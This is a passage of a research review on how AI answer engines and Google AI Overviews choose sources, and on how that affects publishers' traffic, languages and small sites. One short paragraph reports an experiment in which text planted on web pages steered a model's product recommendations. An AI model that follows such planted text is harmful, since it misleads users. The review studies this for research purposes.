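A source can also lose exposure because of its location. For *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about 1,901 news events from April and May 2025 in nine countries. They sent 49,207 requests to three search engines and four language models with web search, varying the user's language and location.

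When someone asked in the local language from inside the country, the search engines took 41.3% of their news sources from that country. The language models' shares were between 3.6 (GPT-4o mini) and 11.6 (Perplexity) percentage points lower. For tourists, emigrants and foreigners, the result depended on the model. Ordinary search engines therefore already favored foreign outlets for local users, and AI search made this imbalance somewhat worse. The researchers tested small or older models through developer interfaces, so the size of the gap may differ in current products.

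A domestic outlet isn't always the better source, and some countries have few of them. The share of domestic sources generally rose with the number of websites registered under a country's own domain, and only Brazil and Argentina averaged above 50%. To separate bias from a shortage of domestic sources, auditors would have to find the domestic articles about each event and check which ones answered the question. Kerche and colleagues drew their events from a news database that could provide many of those articles.

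An audit also has to set the user's location through a signal that the engine uses. In *Location, Location, Generation*, Chen and Koudas (2026) compared 31,200 answers to 300 questions. ChatGPT followed the location that an application declared and ignored the network connection, while Gemini did the opposite. A researcher in Boston who only declares a location in Lima may be testing what Gemini shows to users in the United States.

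A domestic source isn't necessarily local, either. A national paper in São Paulo counts as domestic for an event in a small town in the Amazon. No audit seems to compare how often answer engines and ordinary search use town or regional newspapers.

The closest evidence is indirect. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *AI News Audit* (2026) tested four models on 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. Their answers showed extensive knowledge of the events, but a test without search can't show which outlets an engine would cite. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Favor Major News Outlets* describes a count by SE Ranking, a search-marketing firm, in which ten outlets received nearly 80% of the news mentions in 75,550 AI Overviews. That share alone doesn't show that small papers lost anything, because the same ten outlets may also dominate ordinary search results.

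### Sources in other languages

English sources often displace those in the user's own language. In the BBC study, all six chatbots did worst on questions in Hindi, answering 79% correctly on average, compared with 89% to 91% for the other five languages. English Wikipedia was the most-cited site for the Hindi questions, with 3.1% of citations. Aaj Tak, the leading Hindi-language outlet, had 2.2%.

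The Hindi errors suggest that differences in sources can make answers worse. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the answer came from English pages that gave 10–12% for a different scope and period. Suzgun and colleagues attribute most of the Hindi gap to search, since the models wrote and reasoned well in Hindi. The chatbots did nearly as well in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish as in English, so the problem doesn't affect all other languages equally. However, the test favours the BBC's version of events, because BBC articles defined the correct answers.

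The language gap looks larger or smaller depending on what counts as a local source. Nguyen and colleagues translated three of their mental-health questions into six languages. National web domains, such as those ending in .jp, received 38.0% of citations for Spanish and Japanese, but only 3.3% for Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana.

Also counting pages in the user's language on foreign or international sites raised the share for Twi from 2.5% to 37.6%. For Spanish it rose from 11.3% to 46.2%, partly because of Spanish pages on US government health sites. A Twi speaker may therefore be able to read many of the cited pages, but publishers in Ghana still get hardly any citations.

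These audits can't separate a preference for English from a shortage of good pages in other languages. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) comes closer with a controlled test that gave models only documents relevant to the question. The models still cited English documents more accurately than others. Accuracy fell by about 8% for Spanish and 9% for French, and by more for languages with less text online. Similarity between the question and the document didn't fully explain the difference. This is good evidence of a language bias in the models, but the test leaves out the search stage, where live engines may add to the bias or reduce it.

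### Women and minority authors

No published audit appears to have measured whether live answer engines cite women or ethnic-minority authors less than ordinary search does. BET, a US media company with a mainly Black audience, has argued that AI Overviews will hurt Black-owned news sites more than others because those sites have less money to survive a loss of visitors. This concern about the effects of losing visitors is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of who gets cited.

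The closest experiments concern academic references. *Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) gave four language models the title and abstract of a paper and asked them to choose the most relevant works from a list. The test used 660 papers from 22 fields. It replaced the real authors' names with invented male or female names and showed the same works under both, so any consistent difference had to come from the names.

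GPT-4o chose works with male author names more often when the list had unequal numbers of men and women. The other three models had no consistent preference for men, though some favoured the majority gender, mainly when men were the majority. No model showed a significant gender bias when the numbers were equal.

Studies that ask models to suggest references without giving them a list provide contrary evidence. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) found no significant difference between recommended and real authors in gender, race or nationality. In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Academic Knowledge Production*, ChatGPT-4o's references had a higher ratio of women authors than a large database of publications. But matching the existing mix of authors doesn't prove fairness, because that mix may already reflect past discrimination.

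None of these experiments shows what happens when someone asks an answer engine an everyday question, such as one about running shoes. Many web pages name no author, and when a page does, the extract that reaches the model may omit the name. Auditors could adapt He's method by giving an engine's model the same set of pages many times, changing only the authors' names, and counting how often it cites each page.

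## Why are the same sources chosen again and again?

Audits can show that an engine keeps citing Reuters or Wikipedia, but they rarely show why. The other pages may never have reached the language model, or the model may have processed them but cited a more familiar source. Researchers have tested some of these causes by changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed, which gives fairly strong evidence. For other causes, they have only compared the pages that engines cite with pages that they don't.

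### What the engine can find

Products differ in which parts of the web they can reach. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) counted 23,908 citations to LinkedIn, of which 96.6% came from Google AI Overviews and none from Gemini. Google owns both products, so the gap is more likely due to a difference in access or settings than to how useful the pages are.

Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat (2026), in *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search*, found that the sources returned can differ even within one engine. When they requested pages from X, formerly Twitter, Perplexity's developer interface returned none, but on Perplexity's ordinary website 34% of the sources came from X. Publishers can also remove themselves by blocking crawlers, as the 21 large publishers missing from Gemini did.

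The evidence that shared search indexes contribute is weaker. ChatGPT's citations were significantly less concentrated than Google's results but not significantly less concentrated than Bing's, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's reliance on Bing. But two engines can be equally concentrated and cite entirely different sites. If several engines use the same index, a site that ranks well in it has an advantage in all of them.

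A ranking that seldom changes also keeps selecting the same pages. In the shoe example, the model read pages A and B every time and never read C or D. Live engines tend to cite top-ranked results, but this correlation doesn't show that a high rank causes a citation, because a page that answers the question well may earn both.

A model can also know that a source exists and still rarely mention it. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes a 2026 test by Sharma of 112 startups' products. ChatGPT recognized 99.4% of them by name but mentioned them in response to only 3.3% of general questions about their category. Any answer has room for only a few products, so without the same figure for established rivals, we can't tell how much of the low rate is due to the startups being new.

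### What the model prefers in a page

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) tested how models choose citations from the pages they are given. They took 100 product reviews, replaced the brand names with invented ones, and created pairs of pages that differed in one of 18 traits. Six models then answered questions using one pair at a time, and the researchers recorded which page each model cited first. Across 252,000 trials, 86% of the answers cited only one page, so the page cited first was usually the only one cited.

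When only the order differed, the models cited the first-listed page almost every time. A page on the right topic nearly always beat one on the wrong topic. A page that stated a price beat one that didn't about 86% to 97% of the time in four models, and practically always in the other two. A page dated 2026 beat one dated 2019 in every model.

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of order with real texts and longer lists. Moving a page to the top of the model's input raised it among the citations by an average of 2.8 places for retail products and 0.9 for web questions. If an engine passes documents to its model in ranked order, the leading page benefits both from reaching the model and from being at the top. A tiny lead in the search ranking could then become most of the citations.

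The preference for recent pages works against sources that became established years ago. *Navigating the Shift* compared the ages of pages that had a readable date. For consumer electronics, the median age of cited pages ranged from 62 to 90 days across three AI engines, compared with 130 days for Google's results. For cars, it ranged from 148 to 217 days, compared with 493 for Google. But publishers who can afford to update their pages constantly may gain the most from this preference.

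Style seems to matter less. Vishwakarma and colleagues found that confident wording beat heavily hedged wording in most models, but their hedged text was clumsy, with phrases such as "might possibly deliver". When Puerto and colleagues rewrote ordinary pages to sound more authoritative, the pages rose by at most 0.11 places. Formatting also had little effect in the paired tests.

Puerto and colleagues' experiment also provides indirect evidence on whether models favour machine-written text. GPT-4o mini rewrote the pages and, in the main test, also wrote the answers, so a strong preference for its own prose should have moved the rewritten pages up. Polishing the text for fluency had no significant effect in any of the six subject areas. But the test began after retrieval, so a search system could still favour machine-written pages.

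### What cited pages have in common

Zhang and colleagues looked for such preferences in live engines by comparing 10,000 pages that answer engines cited with 10,000 from ordinary search. The cited pages were somewhat easier to read, with an average US school grade level of 14.6, against 18.2 for the search pages, though both are university level. Their HTML was also slightly more structured, with an average nesting depth of 16 levels, against 15.

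All these differences were statistically significant but small. On every feature, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was under ten percentage points. The comparison also can't show whether the models were more likely to choose readable pages or their searches found different pages.

Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell domains that only answer engines cited from domains that only ordinary search returned. It relied most on a domain's traffic rank and number of outgoing links, and they conclude that answer engines favour less popular sites with more outgoing links. But the classifier's published scores imply that about 60% of the test domains were cited only by answer engines, and that it classified about two thirds of all the test domains correctly. Guessing "answer engine" every time would have been almost as accurate, so these features explain little about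 which sites answer engines choose.

Page length was not among the features. Vishwakarma and colleagues kept the two pages in each pair within 5% of each other in length, and most models still favored the one with deeper coverage. An apparent preference for long pages may therefore partly be a preference for deeper coverage.

### Does a familiar name help?

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on pairs of texts that had the same meaning but different source names. For news, the models had to choose the story with higher journalistic standards. Several models strongly favoured certain outlets, and those with strong preferences tended to favour the same ones. Telling the models to ignore the source had little effect.

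These preferences partly follow expertise. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. And if two stories are identical, the outlets' names are the only clue to their standards, so a sensible person might use them too. It would be more worrying if models chose a familiar source over one with better content.

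Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied twelve models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They first identified the sites that each model chose more or less often when the items met the same requirements. Then they looked at pairs in which one item met an extra requirement and the model chose only one of the two. If the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from a site the model tended to avoid, the model chose the worse item 68% of the time in the median case. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse item 2% of the time.

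Some of that gap may come from real differences between items, which the list of requirements missed. The researchers also classified the sites and counted these upsets in the same runs, which may exaggerate the effect. Their cleaner test swapped only the source labels and kept the titles and content fixed. Models chose products 19 to 65 percentage points more often when they had a preferred label, depending on the model. The increase was 9 to 21 points for papers and 2 to 24 points for hotels, though the hotel increase was not always significant.

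Song and colleagues also showed how training can create such a preference. They trained three small models on 5,000 pairs of products from invented shops. One shop had the better product 80% of the time. When the models later compared equally good products, they picked that shop 70% to 75% of the time. When the shop had the better product in only half of the training pairs, the models picked it about half the time. A source with a good record can therefore keep being chosen even when its current item is no better than a rival's.

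The models also seem to have guessed missing prices from the shop's name, since adding the same price to both products reduced the preferred shop's advantage by 3 to 28 points. A small publisher could reduce this disadvantage by stating facts that a reader would otherwise have to assume.

None of these tests measured citations in a written answer, so we can't tell from them how much a familiar name helps in Google AI Overviews. But models also favour well-known works when they produce references themselves. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the real papers that ten models referenced had median citation counts of 359 to 1,132, compared with 50 to 100 in their fields. These figures exclude invented references, and leaving them out may exaggerate the difference if models reproduce the details of famous papers more accurately.

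Brands can also enter an answer from the model's training data. In *Navigating the Shift*, on average, 16% of the brands and other entities in GPT-4o's rankings appeared in none of the retrieved extracts. For the car brand Infiniti, the figure was 73%.

### From search to recommendation

Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, combines memory and search in one model of how a brand gets into an answer. The author heads Aiso, a company that sells AI-search measurement. In simplified form, the model is

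P(mention) = P₀ + (1 − P₀) · P(L) · P(S | L)

where P₀ is the chance that the engine mentions the brand without live evidence, P(L) is the chance that its search brings up evidence for the brand, and P(S | L) is the chance that it then selects the brand.

Suppose search finds evidence for a running-shoe brand 20% of the time, and the engine selects the brand in half of those cases. If P₀ is 0.03, the brand appears in 12.7% of answers. A famous brand with a P₀ of 0.75 and the same search and selection rates appears in 77.5%. A P₀ of 0.75 is plausible, since one established competitor appeared in 30 of 40 ChatGPT answers that cited no sources. The organization under study appeared in none of them.

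The main dataset has 34,960 answers that GPT and Gemini models gave between June and September 2026 to prompts that didn't name the brand. For each answer, it records whether the listed sources included the brand's own website and whether the engine had added the brand's name to one of its searches.

| Brand's website listed | Brand named in a search | Mentioned by GPT | Mentioned by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
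| No | No | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Yes | No | 49.0% | 58.4% |
| No | Yes | 64.4% | 84.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 91.4% | 100% |

These data can't separate retrieval from citation, because they don't include pages that the engine retrieved but left out of its source list. They also don't show whether an engine recommends a brand because it found the brand's website, or chooses the brand first and then looks for a page to support the choice. When Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same prompt, brand mentions were still 40 points more common for GPT and 49 points more common for Gemini when the brand's website was listed. That rules out fixed differences between brands and prompts as the explanation, but the engine could still have chosen the brand first.

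Past mentions were the best predictor of whether an answer would mention a brand. Given one answer that mentions the brand and one that doesn't, a score based only on earlier runs was higher for the one that does 94% of the time for GPT and 92% for Gemini. Adding the current search signals raised these figures to 96% and 94%. The same brands keep returning, but this may be because they suit the question equally well every time.

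### Prominent creators

Alipour and colleagues studied whether people who already have an audience receive more citations. They chose 44 projects in Web3, a loose term for services built on blockchains, and used public leaderboards of the top 100 people who post about each project on X. They then asked engines three questions about each project and matched the cited accounts to the leaderboards.

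On average, a top-ten creator's share of a project's citations in Grok was 4.3 percentage points higher than a bottom-half creator's. The difference was 4.8 points in Perplexity and 7.2 points when Grok could search only X.

This correlation shows that the engines give more exposure to people who are already prominent, at least in this field, but it doesn't show that prominence causes the citations. The leaderboard's score includes the quality of a creator's posts, and prominent creators may also post more, which gives an engine more pages to cite. An engine could therefore produce the same gap without taking prominence into account.

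The study also reports that, among cited creators, those with more followers tend to rank higher on the leaderboard, but that analysis did not use the number of citations as its outcome. To test whether fame itself matters, researchers could show a model the same posts under different authors' names, as Song and colleagues did with shops.

### Licensing deals

Money might also affect which sources engines choose. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) counts about 280 content licensing deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. OpenAI's partners include News Corp, the *Financial Times*, Axel Springer and Reddit. A deal could plausibly raise a publisher's citations by giving the engine text it couldn't otherwise read.

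None of the audits described so far tested whether a publisher's deal with an AI company changes how often that company's engine cites it. A test could follow the publisher's share of the engine's citations before and after the deal, and use its share on other companies' engines as a control. This would be better than comparing publishers with and without deals, because AI companies may choose partners that are already prominent.

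OpenAI has a deal with Reddit, yet the small OpenAI model in Huang and colleagues' study almost never cited forums, which suggests that deals don't guarantee citations. The deal may matter more in other OpenAI products. If deals do raise citations, small publishers could fall further behind. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that smaller firms are already at a disadvantage because they struggle to protect their content or earn money from it.

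### Can site owners change the outcome?

Generative engine optimization, which means editing pages to suit answer engines, is meant to give site owners a cheaper way to gain exposure. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of them in nine ways. Adding quotations raised the page's position-adjusted share of the answer's words from 19.3% to 27.2%. This 41% relative gain is the origin of the often repeated claim that optimization raises visibility by "up to 40%". Adding statistics raised the share to 25.2%, while stuffing the page with keywords lowered it to 17.7%.

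The model had already received every page in this test, so the test didn't measure a page's chances of being found. The statistics in the rewrites also didn't have to be true. Because the shares add up to 100%, the other four pages together lost about a tenth of their share.

Puerto and colleagues tested nine kinds of rewriting on six types of content and measured whether the model cited the page earlier. Only three of the 54 combinations significantly improved the page's citation position with GPT-4o mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest average gain was 0.36 places, far less than the 2.8 places gained by moving a retail page to the top of the input. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a page can supply more of an answer's words without being cited earlier.

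Rewriting a page can reduce its citations when a test includes the search stage. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes SAGEO Arena, a simulation with 171,003 documents. In that simulation, rewriting only the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and reduced final citations by 6%. Changes that make a language model more likely to cite a page may weaken the page's match with the search query.

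Evidence from live sites is scarce. In a study by Watanabe and Nakayashiki that the survey also covers, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after a site's owner optimized some pages. Visits to the untouched pages also rose 3.5-fold as ChatGPT grew. The researchers estimated that optimization multiplied visits by 1.8, but a check using a made-up start date suggested that chance could explain the result.

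Any advantage also shrinks as others copy it. If only shoe page C adds prices, it may overtake A and B, but once all four pages list prices, none stands out. Puerto and colleagues found that the average gain fell towards zero as more of the ten competing pages adopted the same method. This is partly because one page can move up a list only if another moves down. Readers may still benefit if the new prices are accurate.

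The competition may never settle. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that if the best-matching page gets all the credit, publishers can in some cases keep revising their pages forever, with a short-term gain from each revision. A large company can keep revising more easily than a retired coach with a blog.

None of these experiments compares small sites with well-funded ones, so it is unclear which benefit more from optimization. In Aggarwal and colleagues' test, adding references raised the fifth-ranked page's visibility by 115% and lowered the first-ranked page's by 30%, which suggests that optimization could help weaker sites. Adding a price or a missing fact also costs little. But a small site's page first has to reach the model, and then it competes with pages that rank higher, change more often and have better-known names.

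Some site owners may turn to manipulation instead. In an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues, described in the survey, text written to steer the model raised an invented camera's recommendation rate from 34% to 59%. Engines can filter out such text, but according to the survey, a strict filter may also penalize small businesses that honestly describe their own products, while a loose one favours whoever can publish the most.

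## What does the concentration of attention do to publishers and readers?

Site owners compete for citations to gain visitors, but few readers click on a cited source. The Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 68,879 different Google searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found that these people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after visiting a page with an overview (26%) than a page without one (16%).

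This comparison can't show that overviews caused the difference. Google shows them for some kinds of question more than others, and someone who only wants a definition may not click on anything, with or without an overview. The gap remained when the researchers accounted for the form of the query and each person's habits, but other differences between the searches could still matter. Pew also had to rerun the searches in April to see which produced an overview, so it probably misclassified some pages. The 1% is slightly too low because it covers only the first three sources in each overview.

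### What a citation is worth

An experiment avoids most of these problems. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) paid 1,065 US adults to install an extension in desktop Chrome for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google as usual. Over 95% of the people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure.

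| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without a click to an outside website | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on ads per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The overviews therefore reduced clicks to outside websites by 38%. When Google produced no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that they were otherwise alike. In a later summary of the study, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%.

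The effect on total traffic is smaller, because Google produced overviews for only about 42% of the searches. Across all searches, the group with overviews made 0.52 outside clicks per search, 19% fewer than the 0.64 in the group without them. The gap in total clicks per person was smaller, about 15%, because the group without overviews happened to search slightly less.

Citations made up for little of this loss. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, an opinion piece about the revised study, reports that citations brought about 7% of the outside clicks on searches with an overview, or about 26 clicks per 1,000 searches, shared among all the cited sources. If an overview cites eight pages, the median that Xu and colleagues found, each page gets an average of about three visits per 1,000 appearances. When an overview was at the top of the page, the first ordinary result got 120 clicks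 per 1,000 searches, down from 230 when the overview was hidden. A site in that position would lose about 110 visits per 1,000 searches and gain about three from being cited. These numbers come from different samples, so they are only a rough guide.

Nearly all of the loss occurred when the overview was at the top of the page, as it was in over 80% of cases. In that position, clicks per search fell from 0.60 without the overview to 0.32 with it. When the overview was lower down, they were 0.69 without it and 0.68 with it. But Google chose the positions, so the type of question could explain part of this difference.

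A third group had to use AI Mode for every search and made only 0.36 outside clicks per search. Many of them dropped out or found ways around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

### Google's reply

Google disputed Pew's method, according to Radsch, and its head of Search said in 2025 that total clicks were stable and their quality had risen. Quality could rise if overviews mainly satisfied people who would have glanced at a page and left. The remaining visitors should then stay longer.

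Agarwal and Sen found no such improvement. Visitors spent as much time on websites with overviews as without them, and were just as likely to leave immediately. This is good evidence against the claim about quality, although it doesn't cover everything a publisher might value, such as subscriptions.

The claim about total click volume is harder to test from outside. Overviews could reduce clicks per search but leave total clicks stable if they led people to search more. The control group, which saw overviews, averaged 98 searches, about five more than the group without them, but the margin of error was about 17 searches either way. So the experiment can't rule out a moderate increase in searching that would offset part of the loss. People may also change their habits over a longer period than the two weeks of the experiment.

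### Wikipedia and Reddit

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measures the effect on one large publisher, Wikipedia. Google made overviews a standard part of search in the US in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. The study compares search visits to about 500,000 English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, before and after the US launch, and then repeats the comparison with French. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.5% relative to the German ones and 4.8% relative to the French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

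An earlier version of the study estimated the loss at about 15%, and other papers still cite that figure. The new estimate includes many readers who never saw an overview, since only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss fell on US readers, their visits would have dropped by about 13%, close to the overall loss in Agarwal and Sen's experiment.

The result assumes that English and European traffic would have followed similar trends without overviews. In the researchers' test, the loss was no longer statistically certain if the gap between the trends after the launch was more than about 40% of the largest gap before it. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a loss of 16.5%, though it covered fewer months and a less similar readership. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size.

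Reddit, by contrast, gained comments, at least for a while. Google's overviews can cite ordinary Reddit communities but not those with adult content. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) studied 105,012 communities, using the adult ones as a control group. After Google expanded overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the ordinary communities rose by 12.0% relative to the adult ones. The increase was more than twice as large in communities built on opinions and personal experience as in those built on facts.

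A summary can replace a page that states when a museum opens, but it can't easily replace a long discussion of what marathon training is like. After Google introduced the conversational AI Mode, experience-based communities lost their extra gain in comments, and their extra gain in commenters shrank.

Zhang, Cui and Zhang measured comments rather than visits. Anything else that helped ordinary communities more than adult ones would look like an effect of overviews. Reddit also has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is among the most-cited sites in overviews. A running coach's blog may offer just as much personal experience but have far less chance of being cited.

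### Do small sites lose more?

A fall in total traffic makes attention more concentrated only if smaller websites lose a larger proportion of their visitors than larger ones do. If every website loses 20% of its visitors, each keeps the same share and the Gini coefficient doesn't change.

In the experiment, clicks per search on the first result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 when an overview was at the top. Clicks on the second fell from 0.09 to 0.04, and on the third from 0.05 to 0.02. The first result lost the most clicks, but the other two lost at least as large a proportion, so the first result's share of clicks on the top three rose slightly, from 62% to 67%, though rounding makes the exact change uncertain. Agarwal and Sen did not report results by website size, so we don't know whether small sites lost more.

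Other evidence is mixed. On Reddit, small and medium-sized communities had the largest relative gains. In the chatbot research that Zhang, Cui and Zhang review, browsing losses fell mainly on smaller websites in one dataset, but chatbot users visited more distinct websites in another.

News reports often give much larger figures. Neowin's *AI Overviews are crushing small publishers, as Google search traffic drops 60%* reports data from Chartbeat, a firm that measures publishers' traffic. But a before-and-after figure doesn't show how much of the drop is due to AI Overviews rather than changes in Google's ranking or readers' habits.

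Traffic estimates made from outside a website can also be misleading. Similarweb estimated that worldwide search traffic fell by 15% in the year to July 2025, according to CJR's *Traffic Apocalypse* (2025). Such firms apply their own statistical models to partial data. *Do Third-Party Web Traffic Estimates Preserve Causal Variation?* (2026) explains that these models can smooth out sudden changes or let a change in one traffic source affect the estimate for another. An apparent effect can then be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

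### An older dispute about search engines

Researchers had a similar argument in the early years of Google, which ranked pages partly by the links pointing to them. In *Googlearchy*, Hindman, Tsioutsiouliklis and Johnson (2003) surveyed about three million web pages on political topics and found that a few sites had most of the links. This raised the concern that people would find the most-linked sites first and add links to them, which would push those sites even higher in the results.

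Fortunato, Flammini, Menczer and Vespignani (2006) tested this idea in *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias*. They looked at how a site's traffic grew with the number of links to it, using the relationship

traffic ∝ links^γ

Suppose a site's traffic is proportional to the number of links pointing to it, raised to the power γ. If people only followed links from page to page, γ would be about 1, so a site with ten times as many links would get ten times the traffic. If everyone used a search engine that always put the most-linked pages first, γ would be about 1.8 and the same site would get 63 times the traffic. In the real data γ was about 0.8, so the site would get only about six times the traffic.

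They attributed this to the variety of things people search for. A famous news site may beat every rival when it appears in the results, but it doesn't appear for most specific queries, such as "shoes for wide feet". Search engines can therefore favour popular sites within each query and still spread traffic widely across all queries. Shi and colleagues' more recent click data show a similar contrast between single households and all households combined.

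Fortunato and colleagues studied lists of links, not written answers, so their result doesn't show that answer engines will also spread attention widely. Answer engines may help specialist sites by encouraging longer questions and by turning each question into several narrow searches. But they pass only a few pages to the model, which may favor familiar names, and most readers never click on a source.

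When Google News closed in Spain in 2014, overall news consumption fell by about 20%, according to Athey, Mobius and Pál, as cited by Zhang, Cui and Zhang. Publishers had complained that the service took their readers, but it had also helped readers find them. This evidence may not apply to AI overviews, because Google News mostly showed headlines and short extracts, whereas an overview can answer the question by itself.

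### From fewer visits to fewer sources

Many publishers and researchers fear a feedback loop. Answer engines reduce visits to websites, which reduces the websites' income. With less money, publishers produce less original work, so answer engines have fewer good sources to cite. The answers then get worse or depend even more on the publishers that remain. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps in this loop than for the later ones.

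The experiment shows that sites get fewer visits from Google searches on desktop computers in the United States, and the Wikipedia study supports this. Reddit shows that the effect isn't the same for every site.

A loss of revenue is plausible, and for a site that relies on advertising it follows almost directly from losing visitors. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher earns about $9 to $31 in advertising per 1,000 page views. At that rate, three visits from 1,000 appearances in overviews would be worth about 3 to 9 cents.

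How much a publisher loses depends on how it makes money. Xu and colleagues found ads on 60% of the sports pages that overviews cited but only 28% of the health pages. Some of the pages without ads may depend on subscriptions, which also need visitors. Xu and colleagues note that the music site Stereogum attributed a 70% loss of advertising revenue to overviews, but they didn't measure traffic or income themselves. None of the studies described here compared publishers' revenue with a control group's.

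Lost traffic could plausibly reduce original work, because a publisher will eventually stop making things that don't pay for themselves. Suppose a test of running shoes costs $300 and earns $20 per 1,000 visits, so it needs 15,000 visits to break even. If a small site would have had 18,000 visits, losing 19% of them leaves it with 14,580, and the test loses money. A large site that would have had 100,000 visits still makes a good profit after the same percentage loss. The loss can therefore drive out small publishers and make the market more concentrated.

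Some measured falls in output come from websites whose users contribute for free. The number of questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024). But people may have asked the chatbot instead, which is different from a publisher running out of money. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that Wikipedia articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than others, and found weaker evidence that people also edited them less. Zhang, Cui and Zhang found no clear change in the number of new posts on Reddit.

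Most of the evidence on commercial publishers comes from individual cases. The travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic following the launch of overviews, according to Xu and colleagues. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider cut 21% of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025. Most of that period came before overviews launched, so overviews can't explain all of the decline. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the loss of search traffic. These cases show that publishers are shrinking or closing, but without a comparison to similar publishers less exposed to AI search, we can't tell how many would have done so anyway.

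Nobody appears to have followed coverage of a subject over time to see whether publishers' cuts left answer engines with fewer or worse sources to cite. Other publishers might fill the gap, or AI-written pages might fill it without adding any new reporting.

Whether losing good publishers would make AI overviews worse is untested. Xu and colleagues suggest that overviews would rely more on social media and forums, and that more of their claims would then lack support. But in their data, the credibility of sources and the share of supported claims were largely independent. Losing good sources could still harm readers in another way, since an overview can accurately repeat a poor page.

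### Models of publishers' incentives

*Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which creators compete for attention and choose how much effort to make. Overviews please users but divert traffic from creators. If creators respond to incentives as the model assumes, they may then produce less high-quality content, and users may eventually leave, which would also cost the search engine money. In tests with real click data, overviews reduced the search engine's long-term profit, while citing creators in a suitable way or paying them could increase it.

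If this is right, Google has a commercial reason to stop the loop before it goes far. But the conclusion depends on how strongly creators react to lost traffic and how soon users notice a decline in quality, the two parts of the loop with the least evidence. A company may also put quick growth ahead of long-term profit, especially if it fears losing users to a rival.

*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* describes a different cost. In the model, a publisher's payoff is

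payoff = share of attribution − cost of moving away from its original content

Rewriting pages leaves publishers worse off as a group, because they pay for the changes but their shares always add up to 1. The paper also finds that a rule under which publishers eventually stop rewriting isn't always the best one for publishers and users. The model assumes that no publisher goes out of business, so it can't predict closures.

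Publishers can withdraw from AI systems by blocking their crawlers, but *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that large publishers that did so had less website traffic than they would have had otherwise. A publisher may therefore keep supplying an answer engine even if all publishers would be better off refusing together.

### Faster answers from better sources?

Readers could benefit from the same changes that hurt publishers. Aral and colleagues describe two randomized experiments in which search tools based on language models halved the time people needed for a task. People using these tools were about as accurate as those using ordinary search when the model was right, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. In Agarwal and Sen's survey, people with and without overviews gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction, information quality and ease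 of finding information. This suggests that users notice little benefit from overviews, though satisfaction doesn't show whether they got correct answers.

Relying on a few sources is also less worrying if those sources are good. Xu and colleagues compared websites using PC1, a numerical score for credibility in which higher is better. Overviews did much better than the whole first page of Google results, partly because they cited social media and forums less. But readers mostly click near the top of the page, and there the overviews had no advantage:

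| Ordinary results included | Average score, overview sources | Average score, ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

Aral and colleagues, who used different queries and broader credibility categories, found that overviews cited more low-credibility sources than ordinary search did. The scores also leave out many websites. So the evidence doesn't show that readers now get information from better sources than they would have clicked on.

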